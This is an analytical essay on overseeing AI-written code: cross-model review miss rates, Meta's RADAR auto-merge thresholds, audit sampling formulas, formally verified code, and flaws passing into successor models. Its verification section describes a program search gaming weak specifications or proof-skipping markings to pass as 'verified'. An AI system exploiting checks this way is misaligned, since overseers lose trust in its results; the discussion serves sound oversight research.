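Blind spots may overlap more when a model reviews code written by a similar model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family probably share blind spots because they learned from the same data. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can also only compare the code with itself. The argument is reasonable, but the paper provides no measurements to support it.

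In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets and returned a final version. The reviewers couldn't run the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
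| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's faulty solutions than GPT-5.5 did, as the argument predicts. But Claude was also the better programmer on these problems, which may be why it was the better reviewer. On Claude's ten faulty solutions, a different model did no better than Claude. GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own faulty solutions, so a second copy of a model can catch faults the first one missed.

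Yang and colleagues combined three reviews of each change. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 53.6% of those found later. With one review each from three different models, the figures were 66.8% and 52.8%. If models from one family missed many of the same bugs and other families caught them, the mixed group should have done better. But most of these bugs came from project histories going back to 2015, so the test is weak evidence of how well models review their own code.

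These results are too limited to show how much it matters that models come from the same family. The Bun translation includes one joint miss, in which Claude reviewers let through a temporary number that Claude had left in the code. A company that counts on a 4% joint miss rate is assuming that misses are independent, which nobody has shown.

### Approval rules that depend on risk

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which code changes need human review and can merge some changes into the company's shared code without it. In one year, changes per developer at Meta grew by 51% and lines per change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

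RADAR relies partly on the Diff Risk Score, a model's prediction of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta first used the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when engineers normally can't release code. Meta (2025) says the score helped eliminate major freezes.

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify by risk score | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, fully specified transformation | All | Approve the transformation once |
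| An AI tool on Meta's list of proven ones | Safest 50% | Nothing, if every other check passes |
| Other approved AI tools | Safest 20% | Nothing, if every other check passes |
| An engineer | Safest 5% by default | Review after the merge, or not at all if the change passes stricter checks |

For the last three rows, an AI reviewer also has to read the change. It approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk, such as a likely logic error or a complicated change. The AI tools that Meta uses for routine edits need a 60-day record without incidents, and each has a daily limit of at most 2,000 changes. After approval, an automated change waits for a while so a person can still reject it.

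Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. Adams and colleagues write that one organisation effectively skips the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer, but elsewhere they report a 50% threshold for the same organisation.

#### What Meta's results establish

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. These figures suggest that large numbers of low-risk changes can be merged without causing many incidents. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta gave it the changes that were least likely to fail.

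Selection alone can produce a big difference in incident rates. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The unflagged changes would then cause incidents at about one-thirteenth of the flagged rate, even if nobody reviewed either group. The reported rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge, so they aren't the failure rates of code that no person checked.

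According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is better evidence for skipping human review, though the company that runs the system made this judgement in hindsight.

Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that safety didn't get worse, but they publish only overall rates, not separate ones for before and after. They also report that RADAR reduced review time by 35% and the median time to close a change by "over 330%". The second figure can't be right as written, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that other changes took several times as long.

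Most of the automated changes they describe are routine work, such as removing unused code. A new kernel is a substantial change to the logic and would probably fail RADAR's checks. RADAR might help kernel reviewers by handling simpler changes for them, but its record doesn't justify merging evolved kernels without anyone reading them.

#### Reach, reversibility and the strength of the checks

RADAR accounts for a change's reach mainly by always sending certain code to a person: code covered by financial-reporting law, open-source code and code in certain file paths. Yang and colleagues similarly would let AI approve changes alone only when the changes are narrow and have minor consequences. Neither rule is based directly on how many other systems depend on the changed code, although rewriting a few lines of a sorting function can affect thousands of programs.

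RADAR's published criteria don't include reversibility, perhaps because engineers can revert nearly everything it handles. A company that applied the same criteria to chip designs would miss the biggest difference between a scheduling rule and a manufactured circuit, which is that engineers can't revert the circuit.

The scheme accounts for the strength of the evaluator indirectly. A fully specified transformation gets the easiest treatment because people have already checked what it does, and the listed AI tools get looser limits after a clean record. A program search is hard to fit into such a scheme because it may have an excellent record on one kernel and a weak evaluator for the next, and its record on the first kernel is little evidence of how it will do on the second.

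### What a sample can show

Suppose engineers examine 300 randomly chosen changes out of 10,000 and find no faults. If 1% of all changes were faulty, they would still have had about a 5% chance of this result, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

As with random tests of a kernel, if the audits find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of audits. For 300 audits, that is 1%, or 100 faulty changes among the 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audits with no faults found, which at fifteen minutes each is 750 hours of work instead of 75.

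This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every fault. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits provide about as much evidence as 150 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 2%, or 200 faulty changes. AI reviewers make the audits cheaper, but they also miss faults, as the miss rates above show.

Sampling is better at revealing that a process has gone badly wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes random audits of whether people at AI companies understand the work they are responsible for. The number of audits needed for a probability *d* of finding at least one failure, when the failure rate is *f*, is

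*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up. The first three rows below come from the proposal, and the last applies the same formula.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

If a quarter of a team's projects had nobody who understood them, 17 audits would almost certainly find at least one such project, but they would probably find none if the rate were 1%.

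Each audit would resemble an oral exam. Auditors would first read the code and records, then question the people responsible for perhaps ninety minutes. At short notice, those people would have to explain the design, the results and how the system fails. They could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. A failed audit would block any release that depends on the work until they fixed the gap, and a whole unit could have its right to release suspended after repeated failures.

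The proposed exams would test whether engineers can explain the code they approve, which code review often doesn't do. But the proposal doesn't establish that people who pass such exams release safer code. A team might be able to explain everything about a faulty kernel except the fault, and so still approve it.

Auditors could also choose projects that look important, new or poorly reviewed. They should find more problems per audit this way, but the results wouldn't give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. The proposal therefore recommends keeping part of the sample random. Neither kind of sampling shows whether a particular unaudited change is sound. That may be acceptable for thousands of small edits that engineers can revert, but it is hardly acceptable for a circuit that is about to go into every chip.

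### Checking a specification instead of the code

A machine-checked proof can cover every permitted input, as with the circuits discussed earlier. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides a verified program into a specification of what the program must do, an implementation, and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. A program checks the proof, so a person could accept a thousand lines of generated code after reading only a page of specification.

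The specification itself has to be right, because a proof shows only that the program meets it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets it, and an automated search for fast programs would be quite likely to find that program, because returning an empty list takes almost no time. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

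*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) discusses generated code that passes verification although the proof establishes little. One system it describes, AxDafny, checks for missing requirements, requirements that are always true, and ways of bypassing the proof. Dafny, a language for verified programs, has markings that make the checker skip a section or accept a claim without proof. Programmers have legitimate uses for these markings, but a search that rewards "verified" code could exploit them unless the evaluator forbids them.

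Language models have become fairly good at writing such programs when someone else supplies the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 12,504 specifications in three languages.

| Language | Specifications with a verified solution |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The problems differ between the languages, so the table is only a rough comparison of difficulty. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. On the narrower task of supplying proofs for existing Dafny programs, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

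Proofs are useful for evolved code only to the extent that engineers can specify what it should do. For Borg's scheduling rule, a proof could show that the formula never divides by zero, as long as every job requests some processor capacity and some memory. It couldn't show how much capacity the rule recovers, because that depends on which jobs arrive. For a kernel, the specification would also need an error tolerance.

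### When discovered code helps train the model behind the search

Google's tile-size heuristic helps train Gemini, the model family that proposed it. It cut training time by a measured 1%, which would shorten a 100-day run to 99 days. Ten such improvements in a row would save just under 10%. These savings in time and money don't show that the next model will be any better at finding code.

A separate claim is that errors or preferences of the proposing model could pass through the code into its successor.

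A small error in a training kernel could plausibly build up, since the kernel helps determine every later update of the model and the error can recur millions of times. If each of a million steps adds an error of 0.000001 to some number, errors that are randomly positive or negative mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.001, while errors in the same direction add up to 1. A kernel with either kind of error would pass a single-step test with a loose tolerance. Training may correct some of the drift, and the Gemini heuristic leaves the kernel's mathematics unchanged, so this case seems fairly safe. A search that rewrote the calculation would carry more risk.

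The language model's preferences are much less likely to be passed on. The language model influences which candidates exist, but the evaluator selects among them by speed, so a preference would survive only if it slowed the code little or not at all. A rule for picking tile sizes can also have very little influence on what a model learns to value. A search could have more influence if it could change the training data or the behaviour that training rewards.

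*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that flaws in AI-produced research could pass into trained models, where they might escape detection and would require retraining to fix. The proposal gives no data or example of this happening, but it quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If that is common, fewer people could notice a faulty kernel, but his remark isn't evidence that a fault has passed from one model to the next.

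The most direct test for errors would be to train the same model with the old and new code and compare the results. Google doesn't appear to have published such a comparison for its heuristic. The comparison would be very expensive at Gemini's scale, and it could still miss a small effect because two training runs can differ by chance.
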